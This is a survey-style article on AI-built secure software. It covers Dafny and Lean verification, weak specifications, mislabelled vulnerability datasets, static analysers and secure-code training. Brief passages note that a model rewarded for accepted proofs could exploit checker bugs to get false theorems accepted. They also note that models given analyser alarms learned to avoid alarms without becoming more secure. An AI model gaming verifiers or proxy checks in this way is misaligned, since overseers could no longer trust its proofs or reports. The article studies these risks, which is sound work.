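# Two bottlenecks to AI-built secure software: training data and formal specifications

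## Program, specification and proof

Secure program synthesis means automatically producing software along with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a stated security requirement. It combines the older fields of program synthesis, which builds programs from descriptions of what they should do, and formal verification, which uses machine-checked reasoning to prove that a program meets a precise description on every allowed input. Language models have made programs easy to produce and are making proofs easier. Two bottlenecks remain: models have little verified code to learn from, and the people who want software can seldom state formally what it must and must not do.

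The practical case for proof is that models now write code faster than people can read it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the codebase. Output per engineer roughly doubled within ten months, and so did the load on each reviewer. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved without comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, so the study gives no sign that quality fell. But these measures can miss a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an attacker make software do what its owner did not intend), which can sit in working code for years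 before anyone has a reason to revert it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in human review across open-source AI research repositories as signs of automation grew. The survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that using AI to review code removes the difficulty of keeping up with review.

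Tests need no human reader, but they try only finitely many inputs. A function that takes ten 32-bit integers has 2³²⁰ possible inputs, about 10⁹⁶, and a test suite might try fifty of them. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) points out that passing every test shows only that the software works on the tested cases. Many critical bugs, the paper adds, turn up in edge cases that nobody thought to test, and attackers look for those bugs.

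### Copying an array

Formal verification proves that a program meets its formal specification for every input, rather than testing a sample of inputs. The specification states, in a logic or another checkable notation, what the program must do or must never do. For a single function, it usually consists of a precondition, which must be true of the inputs before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must be true of the result afterwards.

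A function that copies one array (a numbered row of cells) into another has the precondition that the target is at least as long as the source. Otherwise, the function could write past the end of the target into the memory beyond it, which is a buffer overflow. The postcondition is that each copied cell of the target equals the source cell it came from. Here is the function in Dafny, a programming language with specifications and proofs built in. It adapts an example for arrays of equal length from *More Reasoning about Programs with Arrays in Dafny* (Smith and Tinelli, 2020).

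```
method CopyArray(source: array<int>, target: array<int>)
  requires source.Length <= target.Length
  modifies target
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < source.Length
            ==> target[j] == old(source[j])
{
  var k := 0;
  while k < source.Length
    invariant 0 <= k <= source.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < k
                ==> target[j] == old(source[j])
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < source.Length
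                ==> source[j] == old(source[j])
  {
    target[k] := source[k];
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The `modifies` line lets the function change only the target, and `old` refers to a value as it was when the function began.

A verifier is a program, with no language model in it, that accepts or rejects a claimed proof that code meets its specification. Dafny's verifier checks the function without running it. The loop is the hard part because the number of passes isn't known in advance. The programmer therefore supplies loop invariants, which are statements that hold when the loop starts and after every pass. The important invariant here is the second, that the first `k` cells are already in place.

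The verifier first checks that the invariants hold on entry, when `k` is 0 and the claim about the first `k` cells is true because there are no cells to check. For an arbitrary pass, it assumes that the first `k` cells are in place and that `k` is below the source's length, then shows that one more assignment puts `k + 1` cells in place. On exit, the loop condition has failed, so `k` is at least the source's length. By the first invariant, `k` is also at most that length, so it equals the length. Substituting the length for `k` in the second invariant gives the postcondition.

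Dafny also proves that every read and write falls inside its array and that the loop ends. The write to `target[k]` is in bounds because `k < source.Length <= target.Length`. If the programmer deletes the `requires` line, Dafny rejects the program at that assignment. The loop ends because the distance between `k` and the source's length shrinks by one on each pass and cannot drop below zero. The third invariant covers the case where a caller passes the same array as both source and target. Each cell then receives its own value, so the source keeps its original contents.

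For each of these steps, Dafny sends the step's negation to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. If the solver proves that no values satisfy the negation, the step holds for arrays of any length and contents. Dafny also requires a proof at each call to `CopyArray` that the target is long enough. An unverified caller written in another language can break this precondition, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

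Loop invariants are one kind of proof annotation, a hint in the program that lets the verifier complete the proof but has no effect when the program runs. Without the second invariant, Dafny rejects a correct copying function. *Getting Started with Dafny*, the Dafny project's tutorial, gives two main causes of a rejection, which can be hard to tell apart: either the code and the specification disagree, or the verifier could not find the proof. The missing steps can seem trivial to a person. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Dafny could establish that two sequences agreed in every position but still needed a hint to conclude that they were equal.

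### What the postcondition leaves open

Suppose the programmer had instead given `CopyArray` a postcondition requiring only that the target's length is unchanged. Any function body would satisfy it, even an empty one, because a Dafny array keeps the length it was created with. A specification is weak if some wrong programs also meet it, and real collections of specifications contain weak ones. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests how well models write code together with a proof that it meets a given specification, reproduces one for convolution, an operation that blends two sequences of numbers into a third. Its only postcondition fixes the length of the result, so a row of zeros of that length would pass.

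Silva and colleagues classify specifications using A(x), the set of outcomes that a specification allows for an input x, counting both returned values and changes to memory. A specification is strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every x that meets the precondition, and weak if A(x) has more than one member for some such x. It is vacuous if no input meets the precondition, in which case any program satisfies it, and infeasible if some permitted input has no allowed outcome, in which case no program can satisfy it. This definition of "weak" is slightly broader than the everyday one because it includes specifications that let a function return any of several equally good answers.

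Silva and colleagues give the example of a function that computes how many more rungs a ladder needs so that no step exceeds a given distance. The postcondition required only that the answer not be negative, so when they replaced the whole body with a line that sets the answer to 0, Dafny accepted it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a largest step of 1, the original function returns 462.

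Verifying a function's callers sometimes exposes a weak postcondition. Dafny checks a call using only the called function's specification, not its body, so if the postcondition guarantees only the length, a caller that needs the cells to match cannot be verified. Weak postconditions can still go unnoticed where the program sends its results to a person or a network, because there is no calling code to verify.

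By the same definitions, the good postcondition for `CopyArray` is also weak. If the source has four cells and the target has ten, it doesn't constrain the last six, so the function may keep their old contents, clear them, or fill them with anything. If the target is a block of memory that previously held a password, and the program sends the whole block over a network after the copy, the end of the password can be sent too, even though the proof is still valid.

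Either of two obvious postconditions would close the gap. One requires the leftover cells to be zero, and the other requires them to keep their old values. Adding either would make the specification strong, but they contradict each other on almost every input. A program that transmits the block needs the first. A program that updates the opening of a longer record needs the second, because clearing the rest would destroy its data. The code doesn't show which was meant. Smith and Tinelli's version requires equal lengths, so no cells are left over, but the function is less useful. Because a proof of correctness means "correct with respect to the specification", as Brun and colleagues put it, a program can be proved correct against a strong specification that doesn't describe what was intended.

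### Two kinds of tool

Dafny belongs to a family of automated verifiers that includes Verus, for programs in Rust, and Frama-C, for programs in C. In Frama-C, the programmer writes the specification in specially marked comments. With all of these tools, a person or a model writes the code, the specification and the annotations, and a solver looks for the proof. The Frama-C reference snippets in *Formal Disco* (2026) describe the same two checks on a loop invariant, that it holds on entry to the loop and that one arbitrary pass preserves it. They also show assertions in the middle of a function used as intermediate steps in proving the postcondition.

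In proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle, the user writes more of the proof. In Lean, the copying function could be a short recursive definition on lists, and its specification could be the theorem that, for all lists s and t with s no longer than t, and every position i in s, the i-th element of copy(s, t) is the i-th element of s. The user proves this by induction on s. If s is empty, there are no positions to check. Otherwise, the claim holds at position 0 by the definition of copy, and at later positions it follows from the result for the rest of the list. A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof.

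Proof assistants can express properties that automatic solvers cannot handle, but writing the proofs takes a lot of work. Brun and colleagues cite CompCert, a verified C compiler that took roughly 100,000 lines of Rocq proof for 42,000 lines of compiler. With automated verifiers, the author does not have to write most of the proof, but the solver may give little explanation when it fails.

### What a proof still takes on trust

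*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that verification radically reduces the number of things one must trust, but that some always remain: the specification, the proof checker, the hardware and the physical environment. The compiler also belongs on this list, because Dafny proves facts about source code and the machine runs a translation of it. The model of the environment belongs there too. The proof of `CopyArray` assumes that nothing else writes to the two arrays while the loop runs, but a second thread could.

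Tests of lean-zip found flaws in code that its proofs did not cover. Ten AI agents had built this Lean version of the zlib compression library and proved that, for any data under one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed form returns the original. (That theorem is weak on its own, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it.) *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a Claude agent ran the code on malformed inputs about 106 million times and found no memory flaw in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which compiled Lean programs depend. A file could claim a size so large that the runtime's calculation of the memory it needed wrapped round to a tiny number, and the runtime then read data into a space of about 23 bytes. The precondition of `CopyArray` rules out this same error, but here it occurred in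 the runtime beneath the verified code. The agent also crashed the archive parser, for which nobody had written any theorem.

Checkers have bugs too. In the release notes for version 4.32.2, Lean (2026) reported a kernel flaw that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including a false one. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) later described another bug that made a bogus proof appear checked. Lean guards against such bugs with redundancy. A slide deck from Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels, written in different programming languages, that can recheck a proof. The separate checker nanoda did not have the flaw fixed in 4.32.2, although an attacker could have combined that flaw with an unrelated bug in nanoda. Such attacks require a proof written to deceive, so they matter little to a mathematician checking her own work but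 more to anyone who accepts proofs from an untrusted source. A model rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted should probably count as an untrusted source.

### The synthesis task and its two bottlenecks

Secure program synthesis asks for three objects: a program S, a specification φ of what it means for that program to be secure, and a proof P that S satisfies φ. In symbols,

P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

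where S ⊨ φ reads "S satisfies φ" and P ⊢ reads "P proves that". For the copying function, S is the loop. φ is the precondition and postcondition, including whatever someone decides about the leftover cells. P consists of the invariants and the reasoning the solver builds on them.

Some of φ is the same for nearly every program. Brun and colleagues list the absence of crashes, infinite loops and memory errors among the expectations that programmers take for granted, and Dafny proves several of these by default. The rest of φ depends on the program, because security has no mathematical definition until someone decides which behaviours are wanted. For example, old values in an array may be a leak or a record worth keeping, depending on how the array is used.

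The first bottleneck is training data. Ordinary repositories contain many programs but seldom include φ or P, and Brun and colleagues find that data scarcity affects virtually all verification-oriented programming. A verifier partly eases the shortage, since a model can generate candidate programs and proofs and keep only those the verifier accepts.

That filter does not work on φ, and this is the second bottleneck. The verifier checks everything else against the specification but has nothing to check the specification against. Models can draft one, but *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) warns that weak postconditions like those current models write could allow incorrect code to pass formal verification. The intent has to come from people, who do not always know precisely what they want and often leave out what seems obvious to them. Someone who asks for "a copy" has probably never thought about the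 leftover cells. Such omissions can also get back into the training data. If a collection of verified examples includes copying functions whose specifications fix only the array's length, the verifier will let a function with an empty body into the collection as a correct solution.

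## Why code cannot easily be labelled secure

Most of the code that language models learn from has never been formally verified, so anyone who wants to train a model on secure code needs another way to identify it. Working code is easy to identify, because a collector can run each program on some tests and keep those that pass. The tests cover few inputs, but anyone can rerun them to check the result. Calling a program secure, however, means claiming that no input lets an attacker misuse it, even when attackers are searching for a case the programmer overlooked.

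A single input that triggers a flaw shows that a program is insecure, but only a proof can show that it is secure, and then only for the properties in the proof's specification. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) makes the same point: in practice, people can be certain that a vulnerability is present but never that none is. According to *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023), a function is usually labelled "non-vulnerable" only because it has not been labelled "vulnerable". The label means that some search found no vulnerability, and it is only as reliable as that search.

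### Commits that fix a known flaw

The largest datasets start from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Its entries often link to the commit (a recorded change to a codebase) that fixed the flaw. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual labelling method. A script labels the old version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable. It labels the new versions, and every function the commit left unchanged, as non-vulnerable. Because this takes no human judgement, BigVul, one of the two most widely used datasets, could include 188,636 functions.

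Labelling every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable causes errors because programmers rarely change only the faulty function. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) traces one case in zstd, a compression library. The fix for CVE-2019-11922 changed four functions, and the BigVul dataset labels all four vulnerable. One of them wrote a byte without checking that the output buffer had room for it, but the changes to the other three only added debugging messages.

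Risse and colleagues examined 100 BigVul functions labelled "vulnerable" and judged that 61 were not the source of a flaw. In 29 of these, the programmer had adjusted the function to suit a fix elsewhere, for instance by passing along a buffer size. In 19, the change had nothing to do with the flaw, and in 13 the commit was not the right security fix. Other audits got different totals, and the table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that each one confirmed.

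| Dataset | Croft and colleagues, 70 functions each | Risse and colleagues, 100 each | Ding and colleagues, 50 each | Zhang and Chen, all functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54% | 39% | 25% | 40% |
| Devign | 80% | 47% | 24% | not audited |
| DiverseVul | not audited | 65% | 60% | 56% |
| PrimeVul | not audited | not audited | 86–92% | 92% |

(Ding and colleagues took their BigVul and DiverseVul figures from the team that built DiverseVul.)

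The three older audits relied on people reading samples, and their standards differed. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed lines were related to the reported flaw, and they also accepted it in ambiguous cases. Risse and colleagues accepted it only if the flaw was in the function itself. On 70 BigVul functions that both teams labelled, they agreed 77% of the time.

Zhang and Chen instead had an AI agent, Claude Opus 5, rebuild the historical programs and try to trigger a fault in each of the 35,849 functions that BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul label vulnerable. The audit cost about $60,000. In BigVul, the agent confirmed 40% of the labels, rejected 43% and left the rest undecided. In DiverseVul, it tested 32% of the functions without reaching a decision, so the 56% is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate. Two people reviewed 581 of the cases without seeing the agent's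 verdicts and agreed with at least 90% of them in every group, but these reviewers were the paper's own authors and had helped write the criteria.

PrimeVul's labels are much more accurate because Ding and colleagues used stricter rules. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the only function changed by the commit that fixed the vulnerability, or if the expert analysis in the CVE entry identified it. That left 6,968 vulnerable functions, compared with 18,945 in DiverseVul.

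Every figure in the table concerns the "vulnerable" label. A training set of secure code depends on the "non-vulnerable" label, and none of the four audits measured its accuracy. Croft and colleagues left it out because they had nothing to check it against. The little indirect evidence that exists is not encouraging. In an earlier study, Croft's team found at least twice as many latent flaws as known ones in its dataset. Zhang and Chen found that 10.5% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable in their three datasets also appear somewhere with a "non-vulnerable" label.

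The repaired version of a function isn't necessarily secure either. In one DiverseVul case, Zhang and Chen's reviewers found an overflow in the function both before and after the listed fix. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset of 503,332 functions, acknowledges as limitations that a commit may be only a partial fix and that the functions it leaves unchanged may contain undiscovered flaws.

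Duplicate functions repeat any labelling errors in a dataset. Croft and colleagues found that near-identical functions with the same label made up about 10% of Devign, 17% of BigVul and 98% of D2A, whose labels come partly from a static analyser. Duplicates also weaken tests, because a model can pass by memorising functions that appear in both the training and test data. Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 3.3% of those in DiverseVul also appeared word for word in the training data, while PrimeVul had none.

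### Static analysers

A static analyser examines source code without running it and flags patterns that often go with a flaw. A clean report is the easiest security label to get, but analysers miss many flaws. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers check 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o, each for one particular weakness. The reviewers found it in 39% of them. CodeQL flagged 34% of the flawed programs and Semgrep flagged 54%. Of the alarms each tool raised, 67% of CodeQL's and 52% of Semgrep's were correct. At these rates, keeping only the programs that one of these tools passed would have cut the share with the flaw from 39% to a little over 30%.

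Analysers have done worse in other tests. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026) compared their warnings with the results of security tests and live attacks. On one set of Python tasks, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model that wrote them, and the analysers flagged 4–6% of those failures. In a set of server applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Semgrep flagged 32% of the exploitable ones. Attacks succeeded against 39% of the flagged applications and 41% of all working applications, so flagged applications were no more likely to be exploitable than working applications overall.

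The most common alarm on those servers was for accepting connections on every network address, which the task required. Many false alarms occur because an analyser has no information about what the program is for. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) classifies 500 false alarms from Java projects. In 37% of cases, CodeQL missed a check that made the code safe. In 29%, the code ran in a harmless setting, and in 28%, CodeQL misidentified which data an outsider could control.

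Analysers are more reliable on narrow questions. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that CodeQL, with corrected queries for specific weaknesses, disagreed with manual inspection on only 3 of 40 outputs, though the paper still treats CodeQL's results as a proxy for security. This proxy becomes less reliable when models try to avoid alarms. Lunghi and colleagues fed analysers' alarms back to models as they wrote code, on tasks chosen because analysers flag their solutions. The share of working programs with no alarms rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but an independent language-model judge, which the team had checked against human reviewers, found a significant security gain in only two.

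### Experts and attacks

Expert review produces better labels but is far too slow. Two security researchers on Risse's team spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions, even though they could see the fixing commits. At half an hour per function, one person would need about fifty years of full-time work to review BigVul's 188,636 functions. Experts checked the SVEN dataset by hand, and Ding and colleagues' audit found 94% of its labels accurate, but it has about 1,600 functions and covers only nine of the weakness types in CWE, a public classification.

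Experts also disagree about whether code is secure. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experts, with seven and eight years' experience, to judge whether each of 50 programs was secure. The two agreed on 33 programs. One judged 30 secure and the other judged 17 secure. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers, who looked for a single named weakness in each program, agreed almost perfectly. Reviewers seem able to tell whether a program has a particular flaw, but not whether it is secure, which is what they would need to know to label it "secure".

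An exploit test runs a real attack. A successful attack proves that the code has a flaw, which may be one that analysers missed. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) set out to study this gap by generating exploits against code that analysers had reported as clean. If an attack fails, the test shows only that this attack did not work on this run. It shows even less if the server was unreachable, because every attack would then fail. When Lunghi and colleagues gave alarms to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash as it wrote server applications, the share of applications that attacks broke fell from 32% to 22%. However, the share that worked at all also fell, from 66% to 48%, mostly because the model had followed the alarm about network addresses and made its servers unreachable.

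Zhang and Chen therefore set seven conditions for counting a failed attack as evidence against a "vulnerable" label. Among other things, the run had to execute the disputed lines, the detection tool had to be able to detect the suspected flaw, and the agent had to explain from the source code why the function was not at fault. Even so, they warn that some of the functions they relabelled may contain undetected flaws.

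### One function, two callers

Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs, should avoid these errors because its makers planted every flaw deliberately. Croft and colleagues found no wrong "vulnerable" labels in their sample of it, but a quarter of its entries have an identical copy with the opposite label. Some are helper functions that write to a buffer without the necessary checks. The same helper appears in vulnerable programs, which pass it values that cause an overflow, and in safe programs, which do not.

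If `CopyArray` were written in C, with no precondition for a verifier to enforce, its safety would still depend on its callers. A caller that passed too short a target would cause a buffer overflow. The function's code would be the same whether or not its callers always passed a long enough target, so reading the function alone can't determine the right label.

Whether a function is vulnerable usually depends on code outside it. Risse and colleagues confirmed 151 functions as vulnerable, and in every case a reader needed information from outside the function to know it, mostly what the arguments could be or what another function returned. They then tried to invent a context that would make each of 90 functions labelled "secure" vulnerable, and succeeded for 82. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives an example from PJSIP, a communications library. A function reads the next character of a text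 without checking that there is one. Whether it can read past the end depends on a type definition and a caller elsewhere in the code.

Stricter selection doesn't solve this problem. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) points out that PrimeVul's builders carefully isolated fixes to single functions, yet the reason for a one-line fix may still lie in another function or in the timing of two threads. Models can still score well on such data, which is a reason to distrust the scores. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on word counts, and it scored 0.86 on BigVul, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector.

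One remedy is to include the missing condition in the label. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) calls its function-level findings "potential" vulnerabilities and states the context in which each would be real. Similarly, `CopyArray` could be labelled "safe if the target is at least as long as the source", which its code alone can support. That condition is a precondition, so labelling code properly requires some of the specification that most code lacks.

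### What a filter leaves behind

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 functions, 100 are flawed. An imperfect filter catches 60% of the flawed functions and wrongly drops 5% of the clean ones. It removes 60 flawed and 45 clean functions, leaving 895, of which 40 are flawed. The flaw rate falls from 10% to about 4.5%.

Even a low flaw rate per function adds up, because programs contain many functions. If flaws occur independently, a program made of 50 functions from the filtered set has a (855/895)⁵⁰, or about 10%, chance of having no flaws. To raise that chance to 90%, the filter would have to catch 99 of the 100 flawed functions. Lunghi and colleagues measured a catch rate of roughly 5% on their first set of tasks. A filter that caught 5% of the flaws and also dropped 5% of the clean code would leave the flaw rate unchanged at 10%.

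Real flaws cluster in particular projects and spread by copying, so they are not independent. At the same average flaw rate, clustering would leave more programs with no flaws and the rest with more flaws each. The example also doesn't address how closely a trained model reproduces the flaw rate of its training data. Its least realistic assumption is that someone knows there are 100 flawed functions. In a real dataset, the filter's catch rate can only be measured against flaws that people have already found.

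### Old flaws in reviewed code

In April 2026, that stock of known flaws began to look badly incomplete. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving Anthropic's model open-source projects and asking it to find a vulnerability. The oldest it found was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that responded to ordinary network connections.

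The flaw was in code for acknowledging ranges of received data. The code checked that the end of a range was plausible but did not check the start. Elsewhere it compared positions by subtracting one 32-bit number from another, which gives the right answer only if the two are within 2³¹ of each other. Positions in genuine traffic always are, but an attacker could choose a start about 2³¹ away, which would test as both below one point and above a later one. The code would then delete the only entry in a list and try to append to the deleted entry. The comparison was sound as long as earlier code checked both ends of the range, so this flaw also depended on context.

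The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have tested so heavily that there are papers on testing it. FFmpeg numbers the slices of each frame and keeps a table of which slice owns which block of pixels, in which 65,535 means "no owner". A frame with 65,536 slices contains a real slice with that number, and the decoder then writes outside its memory. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Human reviewers and automated tests then missed it for 16 years.

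Under the usual method, a dataset built in 2025 from either project would have labelled this code non-vulnerable. A different search later found vulnerabilities in the same, unchanged code, so a "secure" label should include a date and a description of the search behind it. Searches are also now cheap enough to repeat. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

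This is a developer's account of its own model, and over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched at the time, so outsiders could check few of them. Some human checks support the account. Contractors who reviewed 198 of the reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. All 112 bugs that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had reported to Firefox proved real.

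Newly discovered vulnerabilities reach datasets mostly through CVE, where the backlog is growing. Zhang and Chen note that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that in April 2026 the US standards agency NIST said it would prioritise the highest-risk entries for detailed analysis in its vulnerability database. The more accurate of PrimeVul's two labelling rules relies on that analysis.

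The corrections will also be uneven. Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors, partly because a standard tool detects invalid memory accesses as they happen, which separates real findings from false ones. No such tool exists for missing permission checks, because spotting one requires knowing who is supposed to have access.

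## What training on labelled secure code has achieved

Several teams have trained models on code labelled secure, despite the errors in such labels. Most used small models from 2023 and 2024. Models have improved a great deal since, but even the newest often write vulnerable code.

### How often current models write vulnerable code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents, which are models that can read, edit and run a project's files. The researchers removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked the agents to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. Each vulnerability provided three tasks: rewriting a function, a file, or a larger part of the project. Some hidden tests then checked whether the program worked, and others replayed a known attack on it as it ran.

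The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attack in 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24.7%, although 89.1% of its programs worked. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 scored between 16.4% and 22.0%. In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a Java service that imports uploaded files. It used the default loader for the file format, which creates any object named in the file, so an attacker could choose which objects the service created. The service passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests.

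These rates were measured at points in code where human programmers had already made a serious mistake, and the team favoured difficult cases, so results on ordinary code should be better. The Qwen team at Alibaba also co-wrote the benchmark and used Qwen3.8-Max to draft its tests and descriptions, though that model finished only third.

Other benchmarks give lower but still high rates of insecure code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that leading agents wrote working but insecure code in about four in ten tasks from SusVibes, a benchmark built from real Python projects. BaxBench (2025) tests web back ends with working exploits, which succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. Kadam also found that security improved with general ability across thirteen current models.

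Some of the flaws seem to come directly from training data. Wu and colleagues had security experts read 120 failed attempts, and the experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

Coding agents also copy flaws from the project they are working on. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, with security judged by working exploits, the share of secure results averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. All five agents did worse, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The effect was much smaller for web back ends, where the neighbouring programs were unrelated to the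 task. There, the share of secure results averaged 3.4 points lower with insecure neighbours than with none. Even a model trained only on secure code would still be exposed to insecure code in the projects it worked on.

Adding one sentence to the request can make a model's code much more secure. When Wu and colleagues asked for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities", GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max rose from 22.0% to 37.6% and GLM-5.3 from 21.3% to 38.2%, with almost no change in how many programs worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. The first three models could evidently avoid many of these flaws but didn't do so unless asked. A training method should therefore have to outperform the same model given a reminder, which requires no training.

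### Deleting suspicious code before training

The simplest training method is to remove code that looks insecure. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) checked 113,811 Python functions from open-source projects with Bandit, a simple static analyser. They removed the 6,965 functions that Bandit flagged, about 6%, which left 106,846. They then fine-tuned two copies of CodeT5, a small code model, one on the full set and one on the filtered set. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset.) They asked both copies to write the same five functions, each of which programmers often write insecurely.

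The two copies differed in security on only one of the five prompts. When asked to check whether a user exists in a database, the copy trained on unfiltered code pasted the username into the text of the query. That allows SQL injection, in which an attacker enters part of a query as the username and the database runs it. The copy trained on filtered code used a placeholder, which keeps the username separate from the query, but it repeated the placeholder many times and the code needed correcting. For three other prompts, neither copy wrote code that did the job, and for the last, both wrote a correct and secure function.

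Xia and Alalfi call this evidence weak, and a difference on one prompt out of five could easily be chance. The filter also affected only the fine-tuning data, not what CodeT5 had learned earlier. If Bandit misses as many flaws as CodeQL and Semgrep did in the tests described above, most of the flawed functions stayed in the filtered set.

### Pairs of vulnerable and fixed code

Unlike a filtered corpus, pairs of vulnerable and fixed code include examples of what to avoid, and two early systems learned from such pairs. One of them, SVEN (2023), was trained on the hand-checked dataset of about 1,600 functions mentioned earlier. It learned short sequences of numbers, called prefixes, that steer a model towards secure code when placed before the model's input.

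SafeCoder (2024) fine-tuned the model itself. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) reports that SafeCoder's builders searched 145 million commits and found 1,211 candidate fixes, of which 465 passed manual checking. These covered 23 weakness types very unevenly, with 71 examples of one type and a single example of another. Training made the fixed code more likely and penalised the vulnerable code. It also included ordinary programming examples so that the model kept its general skills.

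Li and colleagues worked around the shortage with synthetic data, meaning training examples written by another model. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the public descriptions of 44 weakness types and first had them write 1,560 deliberately vulnerable snippets. Two analysers, CodeQL and SonarQube, both flagged 475 of these as vulnerable, and the models then wrote five fixes for each. After the team checked the fixes with the analysers and removed overlaps with its tests, 856 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code remained. Separately, the models wrote secure code directly until 15,600 snippets had passed both analysers. Model fees for all of this came to about $224.

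The larger set gave better results. CodeQL passed 47.6% of the code written by CodeLlama-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, before it was trained on the 15,600 snippets, and 69.8% afterwards. On CWEval, a benchmark that tests both function and security, the share of programs that passed both kinds of test rose from 8.9% to 22.9%. Li and colleagues correctly report this as a 157% improvement, but more than three quarters of the programs still failed at least one kind of test.

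Other models gained less. On CWEval, Mistral-7B rose from 12.5% to 18.3%, and CodeGen2-7B from 7.4% to 7.5%. Training on the 856 pairs also nearly halved the share of ordinary programming problems that CodeGen2-7B solved, from 15.3% to 8.1%. The vulnerable half of each pair may have contributed little. When Li and colleagues cut the larger set to 865 secure snippets, training on those snippets produced about the same CodeQL scores as training on the pairs.

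### Training on the lines that differ

The secure and insecure versions of a program are usually almost identical. In the username example, they differ only in how one line builds the query. Standard preference training, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, compares the probabilities of the two whole programs, so most of the code it compares is unrelated to security.

In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) proposed localized preference optimization, which compares only the parts that differ between secure and insecure versions of a program. Their dataset, DiSCo, has 9,987 pairs of Python programs written by GPT-4o, covering 431 weakness types. Each pair comes with an explanation of the flaw and the fix. They made the pairs by combining 534 known security issues with 75 libraries that often cause trouble. The analysers CodeQL and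 Bandit still flagged 37.4% of the programs meant to be secure. The team sent the warnings back to GPT-4o for one round of corrections, which cut the figure to 12.7%.

The model first learns to write the explanation and then the secure program. The preference stage follows. Write y⁺ for the secure program and y⁻ for the insecure one. Let D⁺ be the tokens (the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time) found in y⁺ but not in y⁻, and D⁻ the reverse. Training raises

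Δ = β × [ (sum of log p over D⁺) / |y⁺| − (sum of log p over D⁻) / |y⁻| ]

where p is the probability that the model gives each token, |y| is the length of a program in tokens, and β is a scaling constant. The quantity that training minimises is

−log σ(Δ − γ) − α × (sum of log p over the other tokens of y⁺)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the secure tokens become more likely than the insecure ones, and there is little left to gain once Δ is well above the margin γ. The second term, with a small weight α, keeps the rest of the program likely too.

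For StarCoder2-7B, the method cut the share of programs with at least one analyser warning from 56.3% to 11.4% on one benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data cut it to 31.6%, and standard preference training to 32.0%. The share of ordinary programming problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 33.2% to 38.9%. However, the preference stage can undo much of such a gain. Mistral-7B's success rate on those problems rose from 27.4% to 37.1% after fine-tuning, then fell to 28.7% after the preference stage.

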